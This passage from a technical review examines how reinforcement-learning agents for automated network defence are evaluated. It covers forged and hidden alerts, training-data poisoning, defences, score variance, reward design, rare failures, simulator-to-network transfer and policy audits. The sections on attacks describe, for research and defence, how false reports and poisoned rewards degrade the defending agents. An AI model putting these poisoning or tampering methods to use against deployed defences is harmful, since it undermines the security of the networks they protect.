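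An attacker that can either add or hide one alert does much more damage. It forges the web server alert at step 1, then hides the database alert at steps 2, 3 and 4 while the agent waits. At step 5 it lets the true alert through, because a restore then subtracts a point and comes too late to prevent any loss. The return is −1.1 − 30 − 11 = −42.1. An attacker that can change two alerts at once can hide the database alert and also make the agent restore the web server at every step.

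| What the attacker may change at each step | Worst return |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.1 |
| Add one false alert | −12.1 |
| Add or hide one alert | −42.1 |
| Change any two alerts | −45.1 |

Every row has the same agent and intruder's route, and only B(s) differs. A claim that an agent withstands observation attacks therefore means little without a stated B(s). In this example, the type of change matters more than the number of changes. Letting the attacker hide an alert subtracts 30 points, and allowing a second change per step subtracts only 3 more.

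Some features of real agents would make forged alerts more effective. A small penalty for restoring encourages an agent to act on weak evidence, so a forged alert need not be convincing. Because H-MARL keeps its own record of alerts, a single forged one could influence it for many steps. While a CAGE 4 agent is performing a needless restore, it cannot respond to the real intruder.

### What an attacker can forge

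Research on image recognition usually defines B(s) by distance. The attacker may change the brightness of every pixel by up to ε, an amount small enough that the altered picture looks the same to a person. This limit makes little sense for network data, much of which is yes-or-no entries and counts.

*Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (Han, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent whose observation has 80 binary entries, one for each of 32 nodes and 48 links. Limiting how much an attacker can change each entry does not describe a plausible intruder, because a limit below 1 prevents any change and a limit of 1 lets the attacker produce any of the 2⁸⁰ possible observations.

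Limiting the number of changes works better. In Han and colleagues' experiments, the attacker could report one clean node as compromised and one compromised node as clean. With 3 of the 32 nodes compromised, that allows 29 × 3 = 87 false observations. In a stricter version, the attacker had only two candidate nodes for each type of false report, which allows at most 4 false observations. Han and colleagues applied these limits to training data, but a tester could use the same sets of observations to define B(s) for a running agent.

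A realistic B(s) also has to reflect which fields the intruder controls. An intruder with administrator rights on a PC can falsify what that PC reports about itself, but it can't erase a separate sensor's record of the PC's traffic. It can raise a connection count by making more connections, but it can't lower the part of the count that comes from machines it doesn't control. The fields also have to agree with each other, since a forged file transfer with no matching traffic is easy to catch. B(s) grows during an attack because each machine the intruder takes over gives it more data to falsify.

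Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) come closer to this in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* with Shadow-Jitter, their model of tampering with telemetry (the logs, traffic records and measurements that a network's sensors collect). Four numbers define the attacker: the size of each change (ε), the share of data channels it controls (κ), the longest delay it can add (Δₘₐₓ), and the amount of poisoned historical data relative to the original (ρ). Data in the other channels stays untouched. Zhang et al. also assume that at least one trustworthy channel survives and that the attacker can't reach the defence software.

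A weakness of κ, the share of channels the attacker controls, is that it counts all channels equally. With 50 channels and κ = 0.1, the attacker controls five, which might include every alert from the database or nothing important. A tester would do better to list the channels an intruder could reach from each machine.

Making such a list requires an exact description of what the agent observes, and published work often lacks one. McFadden and colleagues found that 22 of the 66 papers they reviewed underspecified the state space.

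### Poisoned training

KEEP and H-MARL Expert learned in a simulator, and their released weights don't change while they run, so an intruder on a live network could not poison them without first reaching the code or data their developers use. An agent that keeps learning after release is much more exposed. Han and colleagues studied this situation in 2018.

The emulated network was software-defined, so a central program controlled how all the switches forwarded traffic and could isolate a machine with one command. An intruder started from three nodes and tried to reach a critical server, while the defending agent could isolate and patch a node, reconnect one, move the server or wait. A detection system found 90% of compromised nodes and, before any tampering, raised no false alarms. Without poisoning, agents trained with two common algorithms, DDQN and A3C, kept the server safe and preserved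 21 and 20 of the 32 nodes respectively, meaning that those nodes were clean and could still reach the server.

In one attack, the poisoner reversed the sign of up to 5% of the rewards. This delayed training, sometimes considerably, but the agent still learned the best actions. Reversing 5% of the rewards at random would shrink the average reward for each action from r to 0.95r − 0.05r = 0.9r, which leaves the order of the actions unchanged. But the poisoner chose the rewards that most increased the training error, so this is at most part of the explanation.

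The other attack falsified the network state that the agent saw during training. In each recorded experience, the poisoner changed the status of two nodes to make the agent's preferred next action look as unattractive as possible. The average number of preserved nodes fell from 21 to 3.3 for DDQN and from 20 to 4.9 for A3C. The attack altered every experience, but at most 2 of the 80 entries (2.5%) in any observation. A percentage limit on poisoned data is therefore a poor guide to the damage unless it also specifies what the poisoner may change.

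Limiting the attacker to two candidate nodes for each type of false report weakened the attack, but the agents still preserved less than half as many nodes as they did without the attack. An attacker without access to the agent could train a substitute and use it to choose false reports with only slightly less success, so keeping the model secret is weak protection. Poisoning only the first three steps of each episode also worked.

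The attackers described above knew the layout of the whole network. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (Han, Hubczenko and colleagues, 2019) used a larger network of 100 nodes, of which the attacker could see only 34 or 51. The attacker trained its substitute agent on the visible part. Without poisoning, the defender's best policies preserved 92 nodes when the attacker saw 34 and 82 when it saw 51.

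The attacks were generally more effective when the attacker saw more of the network, probably because its substitute then resembled the real agent more closely. The strongest attack used the larger view and, at each step, could falsely mark up to two of eight chosen nodes as compromised and one or both of two others as clean. The intruder then took the critical server in almost 100% of the experiments.

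Making more false reports per step didn't always do more damage. When the attacker could choose from six nodes to falsely mark as compromised, one false report of each type per step did more damage than two. Han and colleagues explain that this was probably because the slower attack spread its false reports over more training steps.

These experiments show that a few well-chosen false reports can ruin training, even when the attacker sees only part of the network. The experiments are several years old, and their defenders were much simpler than KEEP or H-MARL. All the tampering took place during training, so neither set of figures measures the effect of an observation attack on a frozen agent.

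### Genuine alerts that mislead

In the three-machine example, the intruder could get the same result without forging anything, by running a noisy scan of the web server from the PC. Both machines would then show true alerts, the agent would restore the web server, and the intruder would move to the database. The return would again be −12.1. In the formal model, B(s) would contain only the true observation, and the scan would change the state s itself.

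Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021) consider this kind of indirect manipulation the more realistic threat. They argue that direct tampering requires control over logs and traffic, which encryption and similar measures can protect. They criticise earlier work, including the 2018 experiment by Han and colleagues, for assuming that attackers have that control.

The argument holds for data in transit and for logs kept on machines the intruder hasn't reached. It is weaker for a machine the intruder controls, which can send false data over a secure connection. The attacker in Molina-Markham and colleagues' own work can replace any program on a compromised machine with a fake one. So the useful distinction is between data from machines the intruder controls and data from elsewhere.

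FARLAND is a framework for training defence agents on simulated or emulated networks. It came out of a collaboration between the research organisation MITRE and the American National Security Agency. In the main experiment, an attacker tried to steal a sensitive file from a network of ten machines. The agent saw counts of events on each machine, such as file copies, web requests, failed connections and signs of reconnaissance. It could isolate a machine or move it to a decoy network, where the intruder would steal a fake file. The agent earned more reward for trapping the intruder than for isolating it, and was penalised for acting on machines that were behaving normally. An episode ended when the attacker stole a real or fake file, or after 100 steps.

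The agent's best configuration learned to let an attacker that followed known techniques win in the decoy network, and the agent's average reward approached 1. When the attack also included actions that looked like ordinary user activity, the agent failed to learn a suitable policy with the same learning algorithm and settings, and the attacker stole the real file most of the time.

Molina-Markham and colleagues describe this as a trained agent losing performance when the attacker changes its behaviour, but the published plot shows an agent that is learning while the attacker deceives it. The result is evidence that deceptive behaviour can spoil training, but it doesn't show how much performance a frozen agent would lose. The settings may also have contributed to the loss, since the researchers had found them to work against the plain attacker, and some other settings produced a poor policy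 even without deception. The results appear only as curves, so a reader can't calculate how often the deceptive attacker succeeded.

*Network Defense is Not a Game* (Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley, 2021) reprints these results rather than reporting a second experiment. Its new contribution is a proposal to define the defender's task as a probability distribution over networks, ordinary users and attackers, instead of one game with fixed rules. A tester could then draw attackers that scan, wait or imitate office workers to varying degrees, and find where the agent begins to fail. Nobody could train or evaluate an agent against arbitrary behaviour, so someone still has to decide which deceptions are plausible.

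### Repairing poisoned data, and the cost when it is clean

Han and colleagues tried a simple defence in 2018. Whenever the agent deliberately chose an action and received a positive reward, they raised the reward by 5%, up to a maximum of 1. They reasoned that an action the agent already preferred was probably good, and that the poisoner was trying to discourage it. This made training much less vulnerable to one of the restricted attacks. On clean data, the agent still learned the best actions, possibly with some delay. But the defence worked poorly on the 100-node network.

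An inversion defence developed for that network is meant to undo the poisoner's changes. Because the poisoner looks for false reports that make the agent's preferred action seem worse, the defence searches for changes to the reported node states that make that action seem better, then trains the agent on the altered data. It can be used without knowing which nodes the attacker can see.

Against the strongest attack, the share of experiments in which the intruder took the critical server fell from almost 100% to less than 30% on average. This average includes cases in which the defender wrongly assumed one or three false reports of each type per step, when the true number was two. In most experiments without an attack, the agent still learned the best policy. When the DDQN agent did not, it preserved one node fewer.

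The larger drawback was that the defence slowed training significantly. It had to search all 100 nodes for every experience, while the attacker had to search only its ten chosen nodes.

The method is also circular. It checks for false data by finding which changes would make the agent's current preference look better. If that preference is wrong, the defence may "correct" accurate data and reinforce the mistake. The researchers also did not test an attacker that knew about the defence and planned around it. The defended Go programs failed that kind of test.

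### Requiring evidence before a disruptive action

Zhang and colleagues' system addresses both poisoned historical data and tampering at run time. They worry that disturbed telemetry will make automated defences overreact, for instance by isolating healthy machines.

The system first learns from past data which network events normally cause which others. It can then flag combinations that don't fit, such as heavy traffic from a machine running no program that could have sent it. It also restricts the order of actions, so that the agent must gather evidence between an initial alert and a disruptive response. Two learned policies then consider each case. One looks for threats, while the other looks for innocent explanations and opposes unjustified interventions. (Zhang and colleagues call the sceptical policy the "Red Team", although it isn't an attacker.) If the two policies disagree too much,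 or a score for the quality of the evidence is too low, a person decides.

They tested the system on CICIoT2023, a public dataset of normal and hostile traffic recorded from internet-connected devices in a laboratory. The system caught 96.1% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.8% of benign cases, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% of benign cases for three existing detection methods. Its false-positive rate rose to 21.2% without the sceptical policy and to 59.4% without the causal model.

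These results are for ordinary test data. Zhang and colleagues' account of the experimental set-up includes no step that disturbs the telemetry, although one figure caption describes the results as a response to Shadow-Jitter. The experiment therefore doesn't measure whether disturbed telemetry provokes overreaction, which is an assumption behind the design. The comparison is with detectors that label recorded traffic, so it doesn't show how an agent's responses would affect a working network. The reported rates imply that about 85% of the test cases were attacks, a far higher share than most networks would see.

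Their mathematical results are more informative about tampering. One is that a check that can only veto disruptive actions can't increase the number of false positives. Another is that tampering can change the false-positive rate by no more than the total variation distance between clean and disturbed benign data, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any event. If the attacker alters 5% of benign records, that distance is at most 0.05, so a rate of 1.8% can rise to 6.8% at most. But if the attacker alters every record slightly, the distance can be as large as 1 even when ε is small, and the bound then doesn't limit the false-positive rate.

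On clean data, the system caught 96.3% of attacks without the sceptical policy and 96.1% with it, a difference well within the variation between runs. But these figures don't account for time, which can matter a great deal to a defender.

Suppose the agent in the three-machine example has to analyse a machine before restoring it, and that the analysis takes one step and is always correct. If nobody has tampered with the data, the agent analyses the PC at step 1 while the intruder moves to the database. It analyses the database at step 2 and restores it at step 3. The return is −0.1 − 10 − 11 = −21.1, which is worse than the −12.1 that the agent without this check scored when an attacker forged an alert. If the intruder needed three steps to leave the PC, the check would lower the return on untampered data by only 0.1 points. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how quickly intruders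 move and how often they tamper with the data.

An attacker can also exploit the practice of sending uncertain cases to a person by creating ambiguous ones to keep the analysts busy. Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping related cases and limiting how many each analyst receives in a given period, leaving lower-risk cases for later review. An attacker that can make its real activity look low-risk would then gain time.

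## What a test score can and cannot show

The attack tests described so far produce a score, but a good score alone does not show that a network is safe. KEEP, for example, scored −193.68 in the CAGE 4 contest. Rice and colleagues put the score for doing nothing at −6,592.68, so KEEP does something useful in the simulation. Anyone who concludes that it would protect a company's network is also assuming that repeating the test would give about the same score, that the points measure defence, that the test was long enough to include rare failures, and that the simulator behaves like the network.

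### How much the score varies

The CAGE 4 evaluation script fixes the environment's random seed but not the agent's. KEEP samples each action from a probability distribution, so running the same command twice gives different scores. Rice and colleagues got −196.5 and −181 from the same two-episode test.

Running KEEP on the same 100 episodes with four sets of random draws separates two sources of variation in its score. Differences in difficulty between episodes contribute a standard deviation of 21.03 points. KEEP's own random draws contribute 59.39 points and account for 89% of the variance. Together these give a single episode's score a standard deviation of √(21.03² + 59.39²) = 63.0 points, so the mean of 100 episodes has a standard error of 63.0/√100 = 6.3 points.

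The top two entries in the contest scored −113.81 and −118.46, a gap of 4.65 points. Their teams released no code, so nobody else can measure how noisy the entries' scores are. If they are as noisy as KEEP's, the difference between their means has a standard error of 6.3 × √2 = 8.9 points, almost twice the gap. Each entry would need about 1,400 episodes for a gap of 4.65 points to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Testing both entries on the same episodes would barely help, because differences in difficulty between episodes account for only 11% of the variance. The CAGE 2 leaderboard gave a better basis for comparison, with 1,000 episodes for each condition and a confidence interval for each entry.

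A hundred episodes are enough to distinguish KEEP from H-MARL Expert, which scores about 51 points higher, but not to judge a small improvement. Two runs of KEEP with identical weights differed by as much as 14.9 points, so a developer who changes one setting and sees a 10-point gain may not have improved the agent. Scores vary more against stronger attackers. Against Wrecker, the standard error of a 100-episode mean rises to 32.4 points.

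How the agent picks its actions affects the score far more than this noise does. An agent can draw each action at random from its probabilities, as KEEP does in its released evaluation script, or always take the most likely one. On the same 100 episodes with the same weights, KEEP scored −187.32 with random draws and −552.22 without them. One possible reason is that an agent that always takes the most likely action can repeat a useless one for as long as its observation stays the same, while a random draw eventually picks a different one. A security team might prefer the version without random draws because it is easier to predict, but that version loses about three times as many points as the one the released script evaluates.

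A score also applies only to one set of weights. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch three times, using its released training code with some faults repaired and a different random seed each time. After 2,000 updates, the three agents averaged −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97, compared with −191.34 for the released weights. Changing the seed changed the score by up to 126.7 points. Two of the three agents were still improving when training stopped, so part of the spread may reflect how fast they learned rather than how well they would eventually have performed. Even so, a company that retrains KEEP for its own network can't assume the new agent will match the published score.

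### What the points measure

The CAGE 4 simulator subtracts one point every time an agent orders a Restore, a penalty missing from the reward tables in the contest's documentation. This penalty accounts for 41.4% of the points KEEP loses, at 77.46 restores per episode, and 27.3% of the points H-MARL Expert loses, at 37.20 restores per episode.

The penalty for restoring machines accounts for 40.3 of the 50.89 points between the two defenders. Without it, KEEP would have scored −109.86 and H-MARL Expert −99.23, although agents trained without the penalty would presumably restore machines more often. Most of H-MARL Expert's lead therefore comes from restoring fewer machines, and the size of that lead depends on a penalty the simulator's programmers chose. An organisation that can rebuild a PC in five minutes might set a lower penalty, and a hospital might set a much higher one.

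The score can change even when the defence doesn't. The simulator subtracts a point for a Restore even when it discards the action because the agent is still busy. H-MARL Expert normally waits until its agents are free. When Rice and colleagues removed that wait, the simulator carried out the same actions as before at every step of all 100 episodes, but the score fell from −136.43 to −282.41.

This makes scores from different papers hard to compare. HC-MARL, a later CAGE 4 defender, has a reported score of −146.2 for one version and about 230 restores per episode in a separate set of trials. With a penalty of one point per restore, the restores alone would lose about 230 points, so either the score leaves out that penalty or the agent restored far less often in the scored runs. Rice and colleagues examined five published comparisons of CAGE 4 defenders and found none that fully stated which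 weights were used, how the runs were sampled, what was scored and which attacker the agents faced.

Counting outcomes avoids some of these problems. *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) compares five defenders on an extended version of CAGE 2 with three critical servers. It reports the average number of times per episode that the B-line attacker disrupted one of those servers, over 100 episodes.

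| Defender | How it works | Disruptions per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Collects alerts and does nothing else | 964 |
| Restore | Follows a fixed rule for restoring suspicious machines | 837 |
| PPO | Learned, using a standard algorithm | 99 |
| Blue-R | Learned, but must choose a recovery action once it finds a compromised machine | 29 |
| Blue-RD | Like Blue-R, but also places decoys when it sees no sign of compromise | 2 |

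An operator can picture 99 disruptions more easily than a return, which in this game combines disruptions at 10 points each with restores at 1 point each.

PPO, Blue-R and Blue-RD use the same learning algorithm, but the last two add hand-written limits on what the agent may do. The drop from 99 disruptions to 2 in the table is therefore largely evidence that those limits work. McFadden and colleagues recommend running an agent that picks random actions from the same permitted list, to find out how much the learned policy contributes.

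A simple count treats every server alike. Cadet and colleagues therefore propose a weighted measure, the resilience drop, calculated over a window of time:

ΔR = Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ nⱼcᵢⱼ.

Here nⱼ is the number of steps at which the attacker disrupted server j, cᵢⱼ is the harm this does to goal i (confidentiality, availability or integrity), and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Dividing by the largest possible value gives a number between 0 and 1.

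Suppose the attacker disrupts the web server at 40 of 100 steps, and each disruption does one unit of harm each to availability and integrity but none to confidentiality. If the three goals have equal weight, the drop is 40 × 2/3 = 26.7 out of a possible 100, or 0.27. If availability has a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, the same attack gives a drop of 0.36. Each organisation still has to choose its own weights, but it can do so after the test, without retraining the agent.

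### Rewards and outcomes can disagree

The reward in most simulators also misses events that start and finish within a single step. If an intruder who holds two machines takes a third, and the agent wins it back in the same step, the simulator calculates the reward as though only two machines had been compromised. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) instead counts compromised machines both during the step and at its end, and uses the larger count. This provides a common measure for agents trained on different rewards.

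The study trained 25 agents with each type of reward and ran each agent for 1,000 episodes. Some agents learned from a detailed list of penalties like the one in CAGE 2. Others learned from a sparse reward, which in the simplest version was one point for every step with no compromised machines. In Yawning Titan, an abstract simulator, networks defended by agents trained on that sparse reward had an average of 2.69 compromised machines, compared with 6.21 for the detailed reward. A second sparse reward, which also subtracted a point whenever the intruder held every machine, lowered the average to 2.00.

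The difference was much smaller in MiniCAGE, the cleaned-up version of CAGE 2. The simple sparse reward, which also required the intruder to be confined to the staff PCs, led to an average of 1.29 compromised machines, compared with 1.41 for the standard reward. The 95% confidence intervals overlapped slightly.

Bates and colleagues recommend sparse rewards by default, partly because they find that the resulting agents carry less risk. Their MiniCAGE results are more mixed:

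| Outcome in MiniCAGE | Sparse reward | Standard reward |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised machines, on average | 1.29 | 1.41 |
| Compromised machines, in the worst 5% of results | 3.11 | 2.02 |
| Administrator takeovers in the enterprise section, per episode | 1.31 | 21.80 |
| Administrator takeovers in the operational section, per episode | 0.33 | 8.12 |
| Disruptions of the operational server, per episode | 0.28 | 0.03 |

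Agents trained on the sparse reward kept the intruder out of most of the important machines. But the intruder disrupted the operational server about nine times as often as it did against agents trained on the standard reward, and the worst results were worse. Someone whose business depends on that server could reasonably prefer the standard-reward agents. All these counts rely on the simulator's hidden record of which machines are compromised, which a live network doesn't have.

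### Failures too rare to appear

An average can hide a minority of bad episodes. Cadet and colleagues sorted 100 attacks on their PPO agent into three groups by pattern. In one group, which contained 16% of the attacks, the resilience drop peaked at about 0.4, twice the peak of the overall average. Rice and colleagues found something similar in KEEP. When they changed only the random draws, scores had a standard deviation of 36.5 points in a typical episode and 335.4 in the most variable one.

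If an agent completes 100 test episodes without losing the critical server, the test rules out only failure rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence. An agent that loses the server with probability p in each episode has a (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ chance of completing all 100 without a loss. This chance equals 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%. For n episodes without a loss, the upper limit on the failure rate is approximately 3/n.

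A failure that happens once in 1,000 episodes would go unseen in about 90% of 100-episode tests (0.999¹⁰⁰). A tester would need about 3,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The mean score doesn't help, because if the failure loses an extra 5,000 points, it lowers the true mean by only 5 points, which is less than KEEP's standard error in a 100-episode test.

These figures assume that the episodes are independent. In its parallel mode, KEEP's evaluation script breaks this assumption by reusing a small set of scenarios. With 12 worker processes, a run of 100 episodes contains at most 12 distinct scenarios. If an agent always failed on certain network layouts, testing it on 12 layouts without a failure would rule out only failure rates above 22%. Rice and colleagues know of no published score that came from this mode, but readers could not have detected the problem from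 the number of episodes alone.

Bates and colleagues recommend reporting the average of the worst 5% of results, a measure from finance called conditional value at risk. It describes bad episodes much better than the overall mean does. In a 100-episode test, though, it averages only five episodes, and it can't include a failure that didn't occur during the test. Even a 1,000-episode test has a 37% chance of missing a one-in-1,000 failure.

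Directed search finds rare failures faster by concentrating on situations where the agent is likely to fail. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tried this on simulated humanoids and racing cars in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. A good agent fails too rarely for a search to learn from its failures, so the team trained a predictor on the failures of less robust versions of the agent, such as those saved earlier in training, and used its predictions to choose tests for the final agent. This method found failures many times faster than random testing, but it can still miss a weakness that the less robust versions didn't share.

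A directed search picks hard cases on purpose, so the share of tests an agent fails is not its failure rate in ordinary episodes. Suppose a combination of network layout and user activity occurs in 1% of ordinary episodes, but a tester uses it in 50 of 100 tests. The agent fails 10 of those 50 tests and none of the others, for a raw failure rate of 10%. To correct this rate, the tester multiplies each failure by 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, which is the ratio of how often the combination normally occurs to how often the search used it. The corrected estimate is 10 × 0.02/100, or 0.2%.

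Uesato and colleagues used this kind of correction to estimate failure rates as well as find failures. The correction works when the tester knows how often each situation normally occurs, as is the case for anything the simulator draws at random. Nobody knows how often real intruders will behave like Trident or Wrecker, and intruders who learn of a weakness will use it more often. A search over attackers can therefore prove that a failure exists, but it can't show how often that failure will occur in practice.

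### How studies fall short of deployment

Everything so far concerns performance inside a simulator. McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers published from 2018 to 2025, checking each for 11 methodological pitfalls that make results hard to trust or apply. Two reviewers read each paper and gave it the benefit of the doubt when the evidence was unclear.

| Stage | Pitfall | Fully present | Partly present |
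|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling | Task not fully specified | 4 | 35 |
| Modelling | Task modelled incorrectly | 17 | 6 |
| Modelling | Missing information ignored | 20 | 20 |
| Training | Training settings not reported | 21 | 24 |
| Training | Variation between training runs not analysed | 38 | 6 |
| Training | No evidence that learning had levelled off | 28 | 19 |
| Evaluation | Use of reinforcement learning not justified | 8 | 21 |
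| Evaluation | Source of improvement unclear | 15 | 18 |
| Evaluation | Environment too simple | 12 | 15 |
| Deployment | Assumptions that cannot hold in practice | 10 | 9 |
| Deployment | Change over time not handled | 23 | 13 |

Each of the 66 papers had at least two pitfalls. The average was 5.8 with partial cases included and 3.0 without them. These figures describe reinforcement learning in security generally. Only 7 of the papers are about autonomous network defence, and the rest cover subjects such as malware and intrusion detection. The review also left out systems with several cooperating agents, such as KEEP and H-MARL.

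Two deployment pitfalls are easy to recognise in network defence. The first is making impossible assumptions, such as that the agent will have accurate, up-to-the-minute labels of what is hostile. The second is ignoring change, which was most often done by assuming that other actors, such as attackers, always behave in the same way.

McFadden and colleagues used MiniCAGE to show how much a small assumption about the order of moves can affect scores. In each step of the game, the defender moves before the attacker. Agents trained that way scored −17.2, but they scored −72.7 when the attacker moved first. For agents trained with the attacker moving first, the opposite change lowered the score much less, from −15.8 to −21.0.

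Training with the attacker always first worked better than the obvious remedy, training with a random order. When tested with a random order, the first group of agents scored −18.3 and the second scored −24.6. A second experiment changed the attacker instead. The scores of agents trained against B-line fell from −19.0 to −104.1 when they faced Meander, much as Foley and Highnam's experts had failed against unfamiliar attackers.

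Real intruders don't take turns. Bates and colleagues also tested a random order, in which the attacker sometimes moves twice before the defender can respond. Their agents did much worse under this order, even though they had trained under it. The best type of reward led to an average of 4.50 compromised machines, compared with 0.90 when the attacker always moved first and 0.61 when the defender did.

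### Evidence from emulated networks

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) divides the gap between simulators and real networks into two parts. The first is how the simulated network, users and attackers differ from real ones. The second is how the designers turn network defence into a learning task, including choices such as the order of turns. Running real software on virtual machines narrows the first part but doesn't fix a badly designed task. Simulated users matter as much as simulated attackers, because an agent that trains without them may learn to stop intruders by disrupting everyone's work.

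In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) say that simulators tend to leave out login delays, partly failed actions, dependencies between services, and staff routines. They describe an intrusion during which an administrator's health check produces a port scan that looks identical to an intruder's, and a backup job opens a session on the same server as the intruder. An agent trained without such coincidences has learned from much clearer evidence than it will get on a real network.

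There are few measurements of how much performance an agent loses outside the simulator. Du and Kiekintveld cite an early CybORG report in which agents trained in the simulator succeeded 66% of the time on a matching emulated network. That single early result isn't enough to predict how KEEP would perform outside the simulator.

Du and Kiekintveld train their agent on an emulated network from the start. The agent builds a model of how the network responds and does most of its practice inside that model, so it needs less time on the network itself. On eight machines with simulated office workers, it trained for three days and lost about half as many points as two other learning algorithms. This is evidence for the learning method, but not for training on an emulated network over a simulator, since the comparison included no agents brought over from a simulator. The two attackers followed scripts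 and could not adapt. Du and Kiekintveld call the test network "operational" but make clear that it had no real users or attackers.

The best evidence that training in a simulator can carry over to realistic networks comes from a larger test in Sweden. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, trained agents in a simulator and tested them on an emulated network of 37 virtual machines, with simulated users and real monitoring software. The earlier tests they found on realistic networks all used fewer than ten machines. An automated attack tool had two hours to work through the network. The agents could shut a machine down or block its traffic to other parts of the network.

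One of the learned agents and a hand-written rule both stopped the attack tool from reaching its goal, but the agent consistently did so with less total harm, counting both damage from the attack and disruption from the response. The rule reacted to every alert and shut down far more than necessary. Five people experienced in reading logs did the same job with the least total harm, mainly because they handled false alarms better than any of the programs.

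This is evidence of transfer, but from only one network and one attack tool. Nyberg and colleagues think the approach needs much more work before it is of practical use. The result also doesn't show that scores in the simulator predict performance on the emulated network. *The MAL Simulator* (2026), which describes the simulator they used, includes only a limited comparison between its predictions and the emulated network's behaviour, and notes that such comparisons have little precedent. Testing whether the scores are predictive would mean running a range of good and bad defenders in both the simulator and the emulated network, then checking whether they rank in the same order, with similar gaps between their scores.

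Realistic tests are also too slow to find rare failures. At two hours per attack, the 3,000 runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 failure would take 250 days. Running fifty copies of the network in parallel would cut that to five days but require 1,850 virtual machines.

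## Policy audits: checking what the agent does and why

Two agents can earn the same score by behaving very differently, and their owners might find one agent's behaviour unacceptable. A policy audit is a periodic check for such behaviour. It requires a frozen policy, a record of the policy's decisions and a written description of what the agent should do. The auditor compares the three and reports any discrepancies.

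For each decision, the record should contain the observation, the probability of each option, the action the agent ordered and the action that ran. The last two can differ. In CAGE 4, for example, the simulator discards an order sent to a busy agent and logs a "Sleep" instead. Rice and colleagues describe a published comparison that counts Sleep actions for KEEP, although KEEP has no Sleep action. The counts probably came from the simulator's log.

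The written account has to be specific enough for an agent to violate. "Protect the servers" gives an auditor nothing to check. For the thirteen-machine office network, the account might read:

- The agent never restores the critical server without a person's approval.
- It analyses a staff PC before restoring it, unless it sees signs of administrator access.
- It responds to an exploited server within two steps.
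- On a network with no intruder, it restores at most one machine in 1,000 steps.

### An audit step by step

The auditor first confirms that the policy under audit is the one in use by comparing cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints that change if any part of a file changes). Rice and colleagues confirmed that the H-MARL files distributed with Trident match the originals exactly. But the retrained KEEP in the same repository has a larger network than the accompanying paper describes, and the repository has no record of whether those weights produced the published results. The settings also need checking, since KEEP's score fell by a factor of three when it always took its most likely action. A short test with fixed random seeds is a useful final check. After fixing KEEP's seeds, Rice and colleagues got identical results from a two-episode run on two computers.

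Next, the auditor runs the agent on a network with no attacker, where every restore is a false positive. Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, ran two CAGE 2 defenders this way, and both scored zero, the best possible result. But only restores lose points on a healthy CAGE 2 network, so an agent that killed processes at every step would also score zero. The action counts ruled this out, because both agents had chosen the sleep action at nearly every step. The test would be harder in CAGE 4, which produces false alarms.

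The auditor then replays a fixed set of attack cases and compares the results with those of the agent's previous version. One way is to feed both versions the same saved observations and compare their action probabilities. If the probability of restoring PC 3 fell from 0.6 in the old version to 0.1 in the new one, the auditor could see the change without sampling noise. An agent with a memory, such as H-MARL, also needs the history that led up to each observation.

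Saved observations show only how the new version responds to situations the old one got into. To see where the new version's own choices lead, the auditor reruns each attack from the start with several random seeds. The two versions' episodes diverge after their first different action, so from then on the auditor compares outcomes, such as how long the intruder held each server.

Checking for forbidden actions requires reading the probabilities the agent assigns to them as well as the log of actions it took. If an agent gives a forbidden action a probability of 1 in 100,000 at every step, there is a 61% chance that the action will never appear in a log of 100 episodes of 500 steps each.

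The next step is to break the decisions down by machine and by stage of attack, such as whether the machine has been scanned, exploited, or fully taken over. A table of this breakdown would quickly show if an agent ignores the staff PCs, as the simpler version of KEEP's design did in CAGE 2.

The auditor also changes one input at a time to see whether the decision changes. If the agent restores PC 3 with probability 0.60 when there is an alert and 0.58 when there isn't, the alert is not the main reason for the restore. The altered observation has to be one the computer network could produce, or the agent's response to it means little.

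Rice and colleagues ran a test of this kind on KEEP by reporting every agent as free, even when it was busy. KEEP's restore orders rose from about 77 to 181 per episode, and nearly all the extra orders went to busy agents. A check in the code around the neural network normally prevents these orders, so an auditor who examined only the weights would have misjudged how the whole system behaves.

Finally, a person reads a sample of decisions and judges whether a competent analyst with the same information would have made them. The sample should include extra cases from rare but important situations. If 1% of decisions concern an alert on the critical server, a random sample of 50 has a 61% chance of containing none of them.

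Some policies are small enough to read in full. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents* (Wei, Bierbrauer and colleagues, 2024), the agent tries to stop an insider from stealing data on a simulated military network. It observes the commands users run and chooses one of four responses: do nothing, change a password, shut down the database server or consult an operator. The learned policy therefore fits in a table with one response per command.

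Two entries in that table look odd. When a user runs "cd", which changes folders, the agent changes the user's password. When somebody runs "chkdsk", a routine check for disk errors, the agent shuts down the database server. Wei and colleagues explain that the agent has recognised "chkdsk" as part of the attacker's behaviour. But they varied the attacker's harmless commands between episodes, so the association may be an accident of the training data. An auditor would want to know which explanation is right before letting the agent shut down a real database.

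### What the scores of two CAGE 2 defenders hid

Claypoole and colleagues, most of whom work at the research institute SRI, examined two agents in detail. Cardiffuni, the Cardiff University entry, won CAGE 2, and Mindrake came third. The researchers ran each agent for 9,000 episodes. The scores broadly matched the official results, but the researchers couldn't reproduce the exact figures.

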